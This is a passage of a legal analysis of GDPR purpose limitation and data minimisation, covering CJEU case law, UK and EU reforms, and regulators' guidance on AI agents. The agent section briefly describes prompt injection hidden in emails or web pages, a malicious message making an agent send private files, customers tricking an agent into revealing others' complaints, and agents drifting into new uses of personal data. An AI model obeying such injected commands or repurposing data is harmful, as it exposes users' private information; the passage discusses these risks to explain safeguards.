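Under the GDPR, a controller does not have to apply the five factors if the data subject consents to the new purpose. The Working Party, writing under the 1995 Directive, instead treated consent as a safeguard that could help make a new use compatible. The trekking company could use its photographs under either approach, but the photo-sharing site would still have difficulty because the GDPR requires consent to relate to specific purposes.

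The test is also unnecessary if the new use is based on an EU or national law that is necessary and proportionate to safeguard one of the objectives in Article 23(1). These include national security, the prosecution of crime, taxation, the protection of judicial proceedings and the enforcement of civil claims.

The Court of Justice considered this exception in *Norra Stockholm Bygg* (C-268/21), decided on 2 March 2023. A Swedish construction company had built an office building for Per Nycander AB and sued for payment, but the client disputed the number of hours worked. Swedish tax law required the builder to keep an electronic register of who was on the site, so that the tax authority could check for undeclared work. The client asked for this register as evidence, and the builder objected that it existed for tax inspections, not for disputes over bills. Two Swedish courts ordered its disclosure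 without redactions. The case then went to the Swedish Supreme Court, which asked the Court of Justice whether the GDPR limited such orders.

The Court of Justice held that it did. Producing the register in a civil case used the workers' data for a new purpose, with the Swedish code of judicial procedure as the legal basis. The Swedish court had to check that the code's relevant rules pursued one of the objectives in Article 23(1) and were necessary and proportionate. It also had to weigh the workers' interests before ordering disclosure and consider less intrusive evidence, such as the testimony of selected witnesses. If it still needed the register, it could have names replaced with codes or restrict who could see them.

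It is debatable whether this judgment weakens the compatibility test. One argument that it does is that the Swedish rules on evidence were general and not written with staff registers in mind. Such rules could give almost any record a second purpose in court, whatever the data subjects expected when they supplied the data. The Court had also been more demanding a year earlier in the Latvian tax case, when it did not accept a general power to request information as a law that restricted the data protection principles.

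The opposing argument is that the exception for such laws is part of Article 6(4), so the Court was only applying it. A judge also has to weigh the consequences for the workers and consider safeguards, which partly overlaps with the five factors. This second argument seems stronger for a controller that changes its purpose on its own initiative, as Digi did, because that controller still has to pass the full test. The judgment matters more for legislators, since it suggests that a fairly general law can replace the test if judges apply it carefully.

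### Archiving, research and statistics

The GDPR's exception for archiving, research and statistics depends on the type of purpose and on the safeguards that Article 89(1) requires. The Working Party did not regard the 1995 Directive's version as a blanket exception, since controllers still had to consider all the circumstances to choose suitable safeguards. The most important safeguard was "functional separation", which meant that nobody could use the research data to support decisions about the individuals in them, even decisions in their favour. Controllers should anonymise the data if they could, and otherwise remove or encode identifying details. They could use directly identifiable data only if the research was impossible without them.

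These categories are broad. The Working Party accepted that "statistical purposes" covered commercial market research as well as a count of road accident injuries from hospital records. Functional separation would allow the department store to calculate how many of its customers were pregnant, as long as nobody used the results to decide which customers received coupons.

### The United Kingdom's list

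The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 moved the compatibility test into a new Article 8A of the UK GDPR. The five factors are almost the same, but the Act lengthens the list of cases in which a new purpose counts as compatible without weighing those factors. These cases include consent, research, archiving and statistics, as well as processing to ensure or demonstrate the controller's compliance with the data protection principles. They also include processing that is authorised by law and necessary for certain public objectives.

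The Act also created an Annex 2 with more specific conditions:

- disclosure to a body that has asked for the data to carry out a public task
- public security and responses to emergencies
- the prevention, detection and prosecution of crime
- protecting someone's vital interests
- safeguarding vulnerable people
- the assessment and collection of tax
- compliance with a legal obligation

The government can add to Annex 2 through regulations, within limits set by the Act. The rules are stricter for data originally collected on the basis of consent. Before using such data for a new purpose in Annex 2, the controller must generally ask for consent again if it can reasonably be expected to do so.

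Suppose a housing association suspects that a relative is neglecting an elderly tenant. Under the five factors, its staff would have to consider whether the tenant expected them to contact social services, how sensitive the information was and what the disclosure might lead to. A cautious employee might delay or do nothing. Under Annex 2, the employee only has to decide whether the disclosure is necessary to safeguard the tenant. This is quicker and more predictable, but nobody has to consider whether the tenant would object or whether earlier promises of confidentiality should matter.

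### The Digital Omnibus

The European Commission proposed a smaller change in November 2025 as part of the Digital Omnibus. The proposal kept the three existing categories but stated that they are compatible with the original purpose independently of Article 6(4). The law firm William Fry's *Insights from the EU Digital Omnibus Package* describes further processing for research as "automatically deemed compatible" under the proposal. The change would make clear that a researcher who applies the required safeguards does not also have to work through the five factors.

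The Commission also proposed the GDPR's first definition of scientific research, in a new Article 4(38). It would cover technological development and research with a commercial aim, as long as the work is also meant to add to society's knowledge and wellbeing and follows ethical standards. Wyber (2026) writes in *What Counts as Scientific Research?* that no EU law currently defines research in its operative provisions, and expects the definition to influence other areas such as copyright.

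EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected to combining the two changes. It argued that a broad definition would let companies present large-scale commercial work, including AI development, as research. The amended Article 5(1)(b) would then make that work compatible with whatever purpose the company originally had for the data.

The member states' negotiators kept the automatic compatibility but rewrote the definition. A February 2026 draft from the Council of the EU (2026) stated that assessing these purposes under Article 6(4) should not be necessary. In another note, the chair of the Council talks based the definition on the principles that researchers should be independent, work systematically and ethically, contribute to scientific knowledge and the public interest, and make their results verifiable. A company that improves a product in secret would have trouble making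 its results verifiable.

Science Europe's *Position Statement on the Digital Omnibus*, published on 27 November, welcomed the progress on the definition in the member states' agreed position from October. It asked for further amendments so that basic, exploratory and reproducibility research would clearly qualify, even with no practical application expected.

Much of the public criticism of the October position was about AI. *AI* (2026), by the campaign group noyb, described the change as creating "massive loopholes", and *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026) reported that the member states wanted to open up personal data for AI training. According to White, the position clarifies the legal ground for such training, but a legal ground does not settle compatibility. A shop that collected addresses for deliveries would still have to explain why training a model on them was compatible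 with that purpose, unless the training qualified as scientific research. The definition of research could therefore matter a great deal to AI developers.

The European Parliament must agree on its own position before it can start negotiations with the member states. Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal* lists the industry and civil liberties committees as jointly responsible. They published a draft report on 25 June 2026, and MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026) found that it largely preserved the GDPR's safeguards on data subjects' rights and automated decisions. On 7 December, the Swedish business federation Svenskt Näringsliv reported in *Digital Omnibus* that Parliament's talks had paused because of divisions within the EPP, its largest political group.

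### Certainty and judgement

A fixed category gives controllers a more predictable answer. A hospital that wants to study old patient records does not have to guess how an authority would weigh five factors, and hospitals in different countries are more likely to reach the same conclusion. This especially helps research that combines data from many institutions, where one cautious lawyer could otherwise delay the whole project.

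The drawback of a category is that it ignores differences between the uses within it. A study of hay fever and a study of abortion are both medical research, but patients might feel very differently about them. Safeguards can protect patients in both studies from decisions based on their records, but they do not address the objections of someone who would never have wanted to take part. Under the five factors, a controller would have to consider what these patients expected.

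Categories also bring back a problem the Working Party saw in formal assessment. If research is automatically compatible, a company has a good reason to call its project research, much as it would have a reason to write a broad purpose if only the text counted. Authorities would still need judgement, but they would use it to decide whether the project was really research instead of whether customers would have expected it.

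## What data minimisation and necessity require

Data minimisation requires that, even when a controller's purpose is compatible, the data it uses be adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary for that purpose. Digi, for example, could test its servers, but perhaps not with real customer records if invented ones would have been enough.

### Adequate, relevant and necessary

Data are adequate if they are enough to achieve the purpose, and relevant if they have some bearing on it. They are limited to what is necessary if the controller could not reasonably achieve the purpose with less.

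Suppose a school is taking pupils on a walking trip and wants the teachers to be able to prevent and treat allergic reactions. A set of data can meet one requirement and fail another:

| Data the teachers carry | Adequate? | Relevant? | Limited to what is necessary? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names of pupils with allergies | No, the teachers would not know what to avoid or which medicine to give | Yes | Yes |
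| Names, allergies and medicines | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Names, allergies, medicines and all past allergy test results | Yes | Yes | No, the teachers can treat a reaction without the old results |
| Names, allergies, medicines and parents' income | Yes | No, income has no bearing on allergies | No |

Adequacy sets a minimum, so the principle sometimes requires a controller to hold more data. Relevance and necessity set a maximum. Necessity is the stricter limit, because data can be relevant but unnecessary, like the old test results. The main judgments are about necessity, probably because a company can nearly always find some connection between its data and its purpose.

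Whether a controller needs one item of data can depend on what else it holds. A shop that wants to warn customers about late parcels needs an email address or a telephone number, but not both. It has to judge the items together. If it considered each one separately, it might keep both because each is useful, or decide that it needed neither because the other would do.

### How the purpose sets the limit

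Whether data is necessary depends on the purpose. A railway needs a passenger's postal address to post a ticket, but not to email it. A broader purpose usually justifies more data, as the Latvian tax case showed.

The same record can be necessary for one purpose and unnecessary for another. *Darashev* (C-312/24), decided on 4 June 2026, concerned a Bulgarian police officer who had been a suspect in a robbery. According to ICTRecht's *Privacy Case Law Blog* (2026), the victims did not recognise him and investigators found none of his fingerprints on their belongings. He was released after 24 hours and never prosecuted. But the police kept a note in his personnel file that he had been a suspect, and repeatedly refused him promotion because of it.

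The investigators had needed the information to solve a crime, whereas the employer kept it to manage its staff. The Court of Justice accepted that protecting the integrity of the police was a legitimate aim. According to ICTRecht, it thought an employer might be justified in keeping such information during an investigation, or after a prosecution or conviction. But the employer's need for the information was not self-evident once the investigation had been suspended without incriminating evidence. The Court left the Bulgarian judges to decide whether the storage was proportionate and covered precisely enough by national law.

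### The necessity test

The Court's reasoning in its data protection cases can be set out as four questions:

1. Does the controller have a real and lawful aim?
2. Does the processing help to achieve it?
3. Could the controller reasonably achieve the aim just as well by less intrusive means?
4. Is the aim important enough to justify the intrusion that remains?

The controller bears the burden of proof. The EU Agency for Fundamental Rights' *CJEU Case C-394/23 / Judgment* reproduces the Court's standard for the third question, under which processing is unnecessary if its objective could "reasonably be achieved just as effectively by other means less restrictive" of people's fundamental rights. The word "reasonably" suggests that a controller can reject an alternative that would be absurdly expensive. "Just as effectively" means that the controller does not have to accept an alternative that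 works noticeably worse. An intrusive method can therefore pass the third question because it works best, and only the fourth question can then rule it out.

*NADA Austria* (C-474/24), decided by the Court's Grand Chamber on 14 July 2026, illustrates all four. Austria's anti-doping bodies published the names of athletes who had broken the rules, along with their sport, the infringement, the sanction and its dates. Several athletes asked them to erase the information. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Monthly Case Law Digest July 2026* (2026), the Court accepted that combating doping was an aim in the public interest. Publication helped to achieve it by deterring athletes and by letting competition organisers and potential employers know whom to exclude. No measure that was less restrictive would have been as effective.

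The Court also had to consider how serious the intrusion was. Publication could expose an athlete to social disapproval and stigma. Anyone could read the page, and copies on other websites might survive after the anti-doping body deleted the original. The Austrian rules already made exceptions for recreational athletes, particularly vulnerable people and whistleblowers, but the Court thought publication might be wrong in other cases too. Before publishing, the anti-doping bodies had to weigh the circumstances, including the seriousness of the infringement and whether the athlete was well known, unless the law itself ensured a proportionate result in each case.

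### Who does the final weighing?

A month earlier, in *NTH Haustechnik* (C-484/24), the Court had considered how much of this test belongs to data minimisation. A German heating company suspected a former employee of selling its goods on eBay and obtained evidence by logging in to her private account, possibly unlawfully. A German court asked whether it could use the evidence, and whether data minimisation required it to assess proportionality every time it processed personal data.

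The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Monthly Case Law Digest June 2026* (2026) explains that data minimisation expresses the principle of proportionality but does not implement it alone. Data minimisation ensures that the data chosen serve a recognised objective and are limited to what is strictly necessary. The rule that the intrusion must not be disproportionate to the objective comes from several provisions of the GDPR read together, including those on the legal grounds for processing. A judge who complies with data minimisation therefore does not have to repeat the whole proportionality assessment for each use of the evidence. ICTRecht adds that this applies if the legal basis for the processing is already proportionate.

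The two judgments are consistent if legislators can do the final weighing in advance for a whole class of cases. If the law does not ensure a proportionate result, the controller must do the weighing. Both cases concerned bodies carrying out duties under national law. A company whose legal ground is its own legitimate interests has no such law to rely on, and must always weigh those interests against those of the data subjects.

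Both judgments kept the test of less intrusive means, but made it clearer that passing it is not always enough. They also made it clearer that a controller may not have to repeat the final weighing for every operation. This could matter for any system that makes many small decisions, since few controllers could do a full proportionality assessment several hundred times an hour.

### Facebook and the contract

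*Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt* (C-252/21), decided on 4 July 2023, is the leading case on when data processing is necessary to perform a contract. Meta collected data about Facebook users from its other services and from their visits to outside websites and apps, and linked it to their Facebook accounts. In February 2019 Germany's competition authority, the Bundeskartellamt, found that users had not validly consented to this. Meta therefore needed another legal ground, and one possibility was that the processing was necessary to perform its contract with users.

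The Court of Justice of the European Union held that data processing is necessary for a contract only if it is "objectively indispensable" for a purpose that is integral to what the contract promises the user. The company must show why it could not deliver the main subject matter of the contract without the processing, and there must be no workable, less intrusive alternative. Processing does not qualify just because the contract mentions it or because it is "merely useful". If a contract covers several services that the company can provide independently, each one needs its own assessment.

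Meta argued that it needed the data to personalise what users saw. The Court accepted that personalisation was useful, but doubted that it was necessary, because Meta could offer an equivalent social network without personalisation. Meta also wanted people to move smoothly between its services, but nobody had to join the others to use Facebook, and each had a separate user agreement. Data from the other services therefore did not appear necessary for Facebook. The Court left the final decision on both points to the German judges.

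What is necessary depends heavily on what counts as the contract's main subject matter. If Facebook's contract had promised "a personalised social network", personalisation would have been indispensable by definition. The word "objectively" seems intended to prevent this, and the rule on separate services stops a company from bundling them to justify collecting more data. The Court identified the service users had actually signed up for and asked what was necessary to provide it. The Article 29 Working Party wanted authorities to treat misleading statements of purpose in a similar way.

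The contract test is also stricter than the general question about less intrusive means, because processing can fail it even if the service would be slightly worse without that processing. Many users may prefer a personalised feed, for example, but personalisation is not indispensable if they still receive a social network without it. When a company relies on its legitimate interests instead, a less intrusive alternative rules out the processing only if it achieves those interests just as effectively.

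Meta could not avoid the contract test by citing its commercial interests alone. According to the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights' *CJEU Case C-252/21/ Judgement* (2023), it would have had to show that it had told users about a legitimate interest, that the processing was strictly necessary for that interest, and that users' interests did not outweigh it. Personalised advertising could not justify the processing on this ground, even though it finances Facebook, according to SCL's *CJEU rules that a national competition authority can find*.

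### A title for a train ticket

*Mousse* (C-394/23), decided on 9 January 2025, concerned a much smaller piece of data. The French railway company SNCF Connect required customers to choose "Monsieur" or "Madame" when they bought tickets online. Mousse, an LGBT association, complained to the CNIL that a title reveals gender identity and that nobody needs one to travel by train. The CNIL rejected the complaint in 2021, as SCL reports, and Mousse went to court.

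The railway's purpose was to personalise its commercial messages. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *GDPR and rail transport* (2025), a press release on the judgment, explains that the company did not need to know its customers' gender identity to sell them tickets. The contract is for a journey, which the railway can provide without knowing how to address the passenger. It can also write to customers politely using a gender-neutral greeting.

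The railway could have relied on its legitimate interests instead, but the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights lists three possible problems, any one of which would be enough to defeat that argument. The railway might not have told customers about the interest when it collected their titles, it might have gone beyond what was strictly necessary, or customers' rights might prevail, particularly because of a risk of discrimination based on gender identity.

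The Court added that the right to object to processing is irrelevant to whether the processing is necessary. Otherwise, a company might collect whatever it liked and point out that unhappy customers could opt out. An opt-out reduces the harm for those who use it, but it does not change what the company needs to sell a ticket. Similarly, whether someone could later reverse an AI agent's action is probably irrelevant to whether the action is necessary.

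*Signposts From Luxembourg* (Finlay, 2026) says the decision prompted many organisations to review what they collect. The judgment shows that necessity depends on more than the volume of data, because a controller can break the rule with a single field on a form. The field here was the passenger's title, which takes most passengers a second to choose and reveals little about them.

### Advertising without a natural limit

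Selling a train ticket requires a small and fairly definite amount of data. Targeted advertising has no such limit, because every additional fact about a person might improve the prediction of what they will buy, if only slightly. A company could therefore argue that it needs everything.

The Court dealt with this argument in *Schrems v Meta* (C-446/21) on 4 October 2024. Maximilian Schrems, an Austrian privacy campaigner, received Facebook advertisements aimed at gay users, although he had not put sensitive information on his profile. 5 Essex Chambers' *Maximilian Schrems v Meta* (2024) explains that other websites, including some for gay readers, contained small pieces of Meta's software, which reported his visits. He also received advertisements for an Austrian politician, according to the Swiss legal site datenrecht.ch.

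The Austrian Supreme Court asked whether a platform could use all the personal data it held for targeted advertising, without limits on time or type. *CJEU* (2024), by noyb, the campaign group that Schrems founded, says that Meta's data on a user could go back to 2004 and included information entered by other people.

In *Case C-446/21, Schrems (Disclosure of data to the general public)* (2024), the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that data minimisation prevents a controller from combining, analysing and using all the personal data it has obtained to target advertisements without a time limit or any distinction between types of data. This applies to data from the user and from third parties, whether collected on the controller's platform or elsewhere.

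The Court gave separate reasons for limiting how long data may be kept and which types may be used. Hunton Andrews Kurth's *CJEU Rules That Principle of Minimization Limits the Personal Data* quotes the Court as calling the unlimited retention of users' data for advertising "a disproportionate interference" with their rights. 5 Essex Chambers notes that the Court based the limit on types of data on the Latvian tax case, which had banned general and undifferentiated collection by a public authority. A company may not use all the data it holds for advertising purposes without regard to how sensitive the data are.

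The ruling rejected a system with no limits, but did not specify how many years of data a company may use or which types it must exclude. The national court had to decide what period was reasonable. A company that deletes browsing records after two years and ignores visits to health websites would not obviously break the rule, but it could not be sure that it complied.

### A limit on the means or a narrower purpose?

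The limit the Court required is hard to explain by asking only whether less intrusive means would work as well. If the purpose is to make advertising as effective as possible, and more data always help a little, then using less data will never work as well. A company would have to give up only data that make no difference at all.

One explanation is that the limit is independent of the purpose. On this view, the intrusion was too serious to be justified by advertising, even if Meta needed all the data for the best results. This would be the same kind of judgement as the final weighing in *NADA Austria*. The law firm DAC Beachcroft emphasises that Meta's processing covered potentially unlimited data and a large part of Schrems's online activity, which could make him feel continuously monitored. datenrecht.ch goes further and treats the ruling as an outright ban on this kind of processing,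 perhaps because the Court thought it violated the core of a fundamental right.

The other explanation is that the Court interpreted the purpose more modestly. Meta's purpose was to show people targeted advertisements, and it could do that with only some of its data, though perhaps less accurately. On this view, the Court reasoned in *Schrems* as it had about Facebook's contract, where it considered what a social network needs rather than what the best possible one needs. The wording of Article 5(1)(c) supports this, since it measures necessity only by the purposes of the processing.

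The two explanations would give different answers if a company could prove that its advertisements did not work at all without ten years of complete browsing records. If the limit came from a modest reading of the purpose, the company could keep the records, because even basic targeting would require them. If it came from the seriousness of the intrusion, the company would have to give up that kind of advertising.

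*NTH Haustechnik* gives some support to the modest reading, because the Court said that data minimisation does not implement the whole principle of proportionality. *Schrems* seems to be about more than necessity, although the ruling cites only the provision on data minimisation. The Court's reasoning relied heavily on how intrusive the processing was, and it called unlimited storage disproportionate without asking whether older data improved the advertisements.

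noyb also argues that the limit applies when users have consented to personalised advertising. If that is right, it is further evidence for an independent limit, because users could presumably agree to a purpose as ambitious as "the most accurate advertising possible", and the company would still not be allowed to use everything. On balance, the seriousness of the intrusion seems the better explanation, although the Court did not have to choose. Meta's approach had no limits, so it failed on either view.

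The choice matters when more resources would always help achieve the goal a little better. A limit that depends on reading the goal modestly disappears once someone states the goal ambitiously enough. A limit independent of the goal's wording still applies, but someone has to decide how much intrusion the goal justifies, and the stated goal does not specify this.

### When nobody knows what is necessary

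The necessity test compares a proposed use of data with the alternatives, so applying it requires knowing how well each would work. Often nobody knows until they have tried. Suppose a hospital wants to predict which patients will be readmitted within a month. Age and diagnosis probably matter, but postcode, prescriptions and the time of discharge might help too. The hospital could train a model on all of them and see which ones improve its predictions, but by then it would already have processed data it turned out not to need.

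In 2020 the computer scientist Asia Biega and colleagues proposed measuring necessity by performance. They studied recommender systems, which suggest things such as films on the basis of a person's earlier choices. In their approach, a system should use as little data about each user as it can while still performing as well as a system with all the data. If *Q(D)* is the quality of the results with a set of data *D*, and *F* is the full set, the controller looks for the smallest *D* that satisfies

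*Q(D) ≥ Q(F) − t*

where *t* is the loss of quality it is prepared to accept. If *t* is zero, the smaller set must work just as well as the full one.

Biega and colleagues considered two versions of this standard. A global version compares average quality across all users, whereas a per-user version requires quality to be maintained for each person. In their experiments, removing data did not necessarily reduce average performance by much, but it affected some users more than others. Suppose a film service discards most of its viewing records and its average accuracy falls from 80% to 79%. Accuracy for people with unusual tastes might still have fallen to 50%, in which case the remaining data may no longer be adequate for them.

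This standard cannot by itself limit collection, because the controller must have the full set of data before it can calculate *Q(F)*. The controller can still use the standard to decide what to delete afterwards.

Divya Shanmugam, Biega and colleagues addressed this in 2022 with a rule for when to stop collecting data. The controller collects some data, trains a model and measures its performance, then repeats the process with more data. From the results it estimates a curve that relates the amount of data to performance, and it stops when the curve predicts that more data would add too little. The hospital might find, for example, that accuracy rises from 70% to 76% between 1,000 and 5,000 patients, and that another 5,000 would probably add less than one percentage point, so it would not collect the rest. The method depends on accurate predictions, and Shanmugam and colleagues found that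 many common types of curve overestimate the benefit of additional data.

In 2021, Bashir Rastegarpanah and colleagues proposed a test for auditors who have no access to the training data. The auditor takes the finished model and replaces one input with the same value for everyone. If the hospital's predictions hardly change when every patient has the same postcode, the model probably does not need postcodes. But testing inputs one at a time can mislead, as it could with the shop's email addresses and telephone numbers. When two inputs contain much the same information, each may look unnecessary even though the model needs one of them.

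These methods replace a vague argument about usefulness with a measurement, which makes it harder for a company to claim that it needs all the data. But someone still has to choose the performance measure and the acceptable loss, *t*. An advertiser that measures clicks will get a different answer from one that measures sales. *Schrems* implies that an advertiser must sometimes accept worse results, so *t* cannot always be zero, but the Court gave no figure.

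The calculation also leaves out how intrusive the data are. A formula that counts items treats a title and a shoe size alike, and would discard a hundred harmless facts and keep one medical diagnosis if the diagnosis predicted better. In 2024 Prakhar Ganesh and colleagues tested several ways of minimising training data and found a mismatch between the privacy people expect from minimisation and the privacy it provides. A smaller set of data can still reveal a lot about the people in it. Performance measures therefore help mainly in judging whether the data serve the purpose and whether less would do, and very little in judging whether the result is proportionate.

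The law can apply the limits in stages when the value of data is unknown. In *NTH Haustechnik*, the German court had to process eBay records to decide whether they were admissible. The Court of Justice of the European Union allowed this, but required the German court to check that the data were limited to what was necessary before disclosing them to the parties or anyone else. ICTRecht mentions removing names, replacing them with codes and restricting access as possible safeguards. The Court of Justice's reasoning depended on the right to a fair trial, so a company could not simply claim the same freedom to look at everything first.

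A staged approach might still suit cases in which performance measures are of little use. A recommender's developer can compare many results because the system makes similar predictions for thousands of people. Someone who searches a mailbox once for a passport number has no such results to compare, but can read the subject lines before opening any messages and stop once they find the number.

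## What data protection authorities say about AI agents

Data protection authorities began to apply these principles to AI agents in late 2025. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's own institutions, forecast technology trends in its *TechSonar Report 2025-2026* (2025). The ICO published a report in January 2026 that it called its "early thoughts", and the AEPD followed with its 71-page guide in February. Mondaq's *Approaches of Turkish and International Authorities to Agentic AI* compares the position of Türkiye's authority with those in the UK and the EU. None of these documents creates new obligations, though national authorities can enforce the law they interpret.

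The Irish Data Protection Commission (DPC) supervises many of the largest technology companies because their European headquarters are in Ireland. Its *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026), published in September, draws on voluntary talks with companies about AI products, usually held before launch. *Ireland's DPC reports a 'significant' increase in AI-related engagements* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that the talks covered about 180 products and that 72% of the DPC's decisions involved transparency. The DPC expects more cases about agents. It reviewed OpenAI's impact assessment for ChatGPT Agent before the EU launch, according to McCann FitzGerald's *DPC Annual Report 2025*.

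The authorities disagree on how urgent the problem is. The Dutch authority warned in February 2026 that highly autonomous agents with broad access to systems could create serious risks, according to Inside Privacy's *Spanish Supervisory Authority Issues Detailed Guidance on Agentic AI and GDPR Compliance*. The head of the UK authority still called agents a future concern after a Dutch warning against tools such as OpenClaw, according to MLex's *Agentic AI a future problem, says UK data protection commissioner*.

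### Stating an agent's purpose

The ICO warns that organisations may set purposes "too broadly" in order to cover open-ended tasks, and it counts this among the new risks of agents. According to the ICO's *Data protection and privacy risks*, an organisation needs a specified purpose for each stage of developing and using an agent, and for the information the agent collects while it works. A company that builds an agent to answer complaints would therefore need one purpose for the old complaints it uses in testing and another for the messages the agent later reads.

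The AEPD starts from the activity and treats an agent as a means of carrying it out, so using one "is not a purpose in itself". It suggests imagining that an office assistant or an outside travel agency did the same work, since the analysis of purpose and minimisation would be the same. In the Lisbon example, an assistant who needed a passport number would probably ask the employee for it. Few employers would let the assistant read ten years of the employee's email to find it, so they should hesitate to let an agent do so.

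The comparison has limits, because an agent can search the whole mailbox in minutes, while a human assistant would tire long before reaching the oldest messages and would probably notice that a letter to a doctor was private. The AEPD accepts that introducing an agent can change the context and scope of an activity and add purposes. The organisation must then review whether the activity still complies with the law, and inform data subjects before using their data for a new purpose.

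That duty is hard to meet if the new purpose only emerges while the agent is running. The EDPS thinks it may be difficult to determine in advance which data an agent will gather and why, and sees a risk that agents will find new uses for data as they pursue their goals. The ICO says an agent may infer sensitive information even when its purpose is unrelated to it. For instance, an agent that arranges a business dinner might infer a guest's religion from an earlier meal request. The ICO asks organisations to assess beforehand whether their agent could do this. If it could, they must either have a legal ground and tell people this might happen, or restrict the agent by technical means.

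### Can an agent's purpose be too wide?

Osmond and Jego (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, compared eleven legal and policy texts with the technical documentation of six AI developers, and concluded that regulators misunderstand how agents work. They dispute the idea that an agent's purpose can be too wide, because they think it is "strictly bound by the system prompt", which contains the developer's standing instructions to the model, and by the tools the developer lets the agent use. If an agent reads more personal data than necessary, they see this as poor engineering by a developer who failed to restrict its access. They therefore argue that regulators should concentrate on permissions.

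Osmond and Jego are partly criticising a paraphrase. The phrase "too wide" appears in Slaughter and May's *ICO publishes report on agentic AI and its data privacy implications*, a law firm's summary that they cite. The ICO itself was concerned about organisations that define their purposes too broadly. It listed processing unnecessary data as a separate risk, and traced such risks to design choices, such as connecting an agent to databases it does not need for its tasks. Osmond and Jego would presumably agree with that.

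The disagreement is over whether permissions can replace a purpose. Permission to search a mailbox covers a letter from a doctor as well as a flight confirmation. A developer could limit the search to messages from airlines, but only after deciding that the agent's purpose is to book flights. If the purpose is "help with my work", the developer has little basis for excluding any messages.

The system prompt is also a weaker boundary than Osmond and Jego suggest. The model has to interpret it, and the AEPD describes attacks in which an agent mistakes commands hidden in an email or a web page for its instructions. Osmond and Jego also argue, in criticising the EU's AI Act, that developers cannot foresee an agent's intermediate steps. If they are right, the developer's settings don't determine which of the permitted steps the agent will take, and some of those steps may not serve the purpose.

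Osmond and Jego's objection is stronger against the ICO's and the EDPS's descriptions of agents "autonomously" finding new uses for data, which can obscure the fact that someone gave the agent access to the data. On balance, the regulators are right that a purpose can be too wide, but narrowing the stated purpose achieves little unless the developer also narrows the permissions, as Osmond and Jego argue.

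### Need-to-know access

The AEPD says organisations should define which services and data repositories an agent may use for each activity, following the "need to know" principle. An organisation can keep a catalogue of approved services and allow only some of them for a given activity. For example, an agent that answers questions about regulations does not need web access if it already has an up-to-date collection of the texts.

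The same principle applies to single steps. When an agent replies to an email, it needs the recipient's name to send the reply but not to check the grammar, and it does not need to analyse the text to send it. In another of the AEPD's examples, an agent has to find out whether an employee is on the guest list for an event. It could ask the organiser about that one person instead of downloading the list and processing everybody's details.

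Such rules are harder to apply to emails, minutes and reports, because nobody can tell which personal data they contain without reading them. The AEPD recommends labelling this material by source, age and conditions of use, and removing personal data that the agent's task does not require. It also suggests filtering what the agent passes from one step to the next.

The AEPD also adopts a minimum standard from computer security called the Rule of 2. Under this rule, an agent may have at most two of three abilities at once: processing unchecked input, accessing sensitive information, and acting without human supervision. An agent that reads incoming email, can open the user's private files and sends replies by itself breaks the rule, since a malicious message could make it send those files to a stranger. The AEPD treats the rule only as a starting point, because an agent can comply and still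 read far more than it needs.

Some actions need a person's approval even when the agent has the necessary access. The AEPD mentions payments, outgoing messages and permanent deletion, as well as unusual behaviour, such as opening a database outside the agent's area of work. Users could also set their own limits, such as requiring approval for purchases above a certain amount.

The organisations and experts that the ICO consulted disagreed about how much access an agent should have at the start. Many wanted users to choose in advance what it could access for a specific purpose, and some expected people to extend this access gradually as the agent proved reliable. Others preferred to give it more information from the start, because context helps it perform better and personalise its results. The ICO said that organisations should not provide access to information "just because it might be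 useful in the future". It compared the necessary controls to least privilege, the security principle that each user or program should have only the access its job requires.

### Memory and purpose drift

Restricting access to a mailbox helps less if the agent remembers what it read there last month. Language models have no memory of their own, so developers add it as a separate component. The AEPD distinguishes short-term memory, which serves a single run, from long-term memory, which persists between sessions. Long-term memory can include facts that build up a profile of the user, records of past actions that serve as examples, and working rules that the agent has refined.

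Suppose a company uses one agent to book travel and plan staff rotas. While booking an employee's trip to Lisbon, the agent learns from an email that the employee has a heart condition, and chooses a hotel with a lift. If it saves this fact in a shared memory, it might take the condition into account months later when it assigns night shifts, even though nobody decided to use medical information for scheduling. Inside Privacy, a blog by the law firm Covington, calls this risk "purpose drift" in its summary of the Spanish data protection authority's guide, and warns that keeping a lot of data "just in case" can conflict with purpose limitation and data minimisation.

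The AEPD's main remedy is to divide the agent's memory. The options range from a single store, where the agent is left to decide what is relevant, to a separate compartment for each activity, case and user. The AEPD lets the organisation choose a suitable level, but warns that in an undivided memory, data from one activity can influence another or reach third parties not involved in the first. A password supplied for one purpose may also become available for another.

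A compartment replaces the compatibility test with a fixed boundary. The boundary is cruder because it also blocks harmless reuse, such as applying a preference for aisle seats to theatre bookings. But software can enforce it every time without weighing the five factors.

Even if an agent's memory is divided by activity, the company still has to decide what the agent should remember within each activity. The AEPD discusses a customer service agent that stores past cases to handle later complaints better. The company should consider whether those records need to contain personal data, since a description of the problem and its solution may be enough. If they do contain personal data, a customer might trick the agent into revealing details of somebody else's complaint.

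An organisation needs logs to reconstruct what its agent did, but they can also amount to surveillance of the people who use the agent. When several activities share one language model, the model's logs may collect personal data from all of them. The AEPD recommends that the shared model record little more than the origin and type of each request, while each activity keeps its own fuller log under the controller's policies.

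The AEPD also recommends strict retention periods, the removal of unnecessary passwords and, for some activities, a way to switch persistent memory off. Telling the agent in a prompt to ignore what it has stored leaves the data in place. Digi's mistake of keeping a test copy after the tests ended would be easy to repeat with an agent, since its memory is designed to outlast the task. The EDPS expects persistent memory and data from many sources to produce extensive profiles, and thinks people would find it very difficult to have their data erased.

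### Who is the controller?

The AEPD treats an agent as a means that the controller has selected, so the controller remains responsible even when the agent chooses its own steps and seems to take over part of the controller's role. The ICO reaches the same conclusion. It accepts that developers and deployers do not fully control an agent's behaviour, but they decide whether to deploy it and how much risk to tolerate. It also expects that some organisations may try to blame agents for errors.

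Dividing responsibility among the companies involved is more complicated. The AEPD again asks what role each would have if no agent were involved:

- A service that supplies opening hours, and cannot link the request to a particular user, has no role under data protection law.
- A company that receives personal data in order to run the language model is a processor, which means that it handles the data on the controller's behalf.
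- An insurer that receives a patient's bill from a clinic's agent is a controller in its own right.

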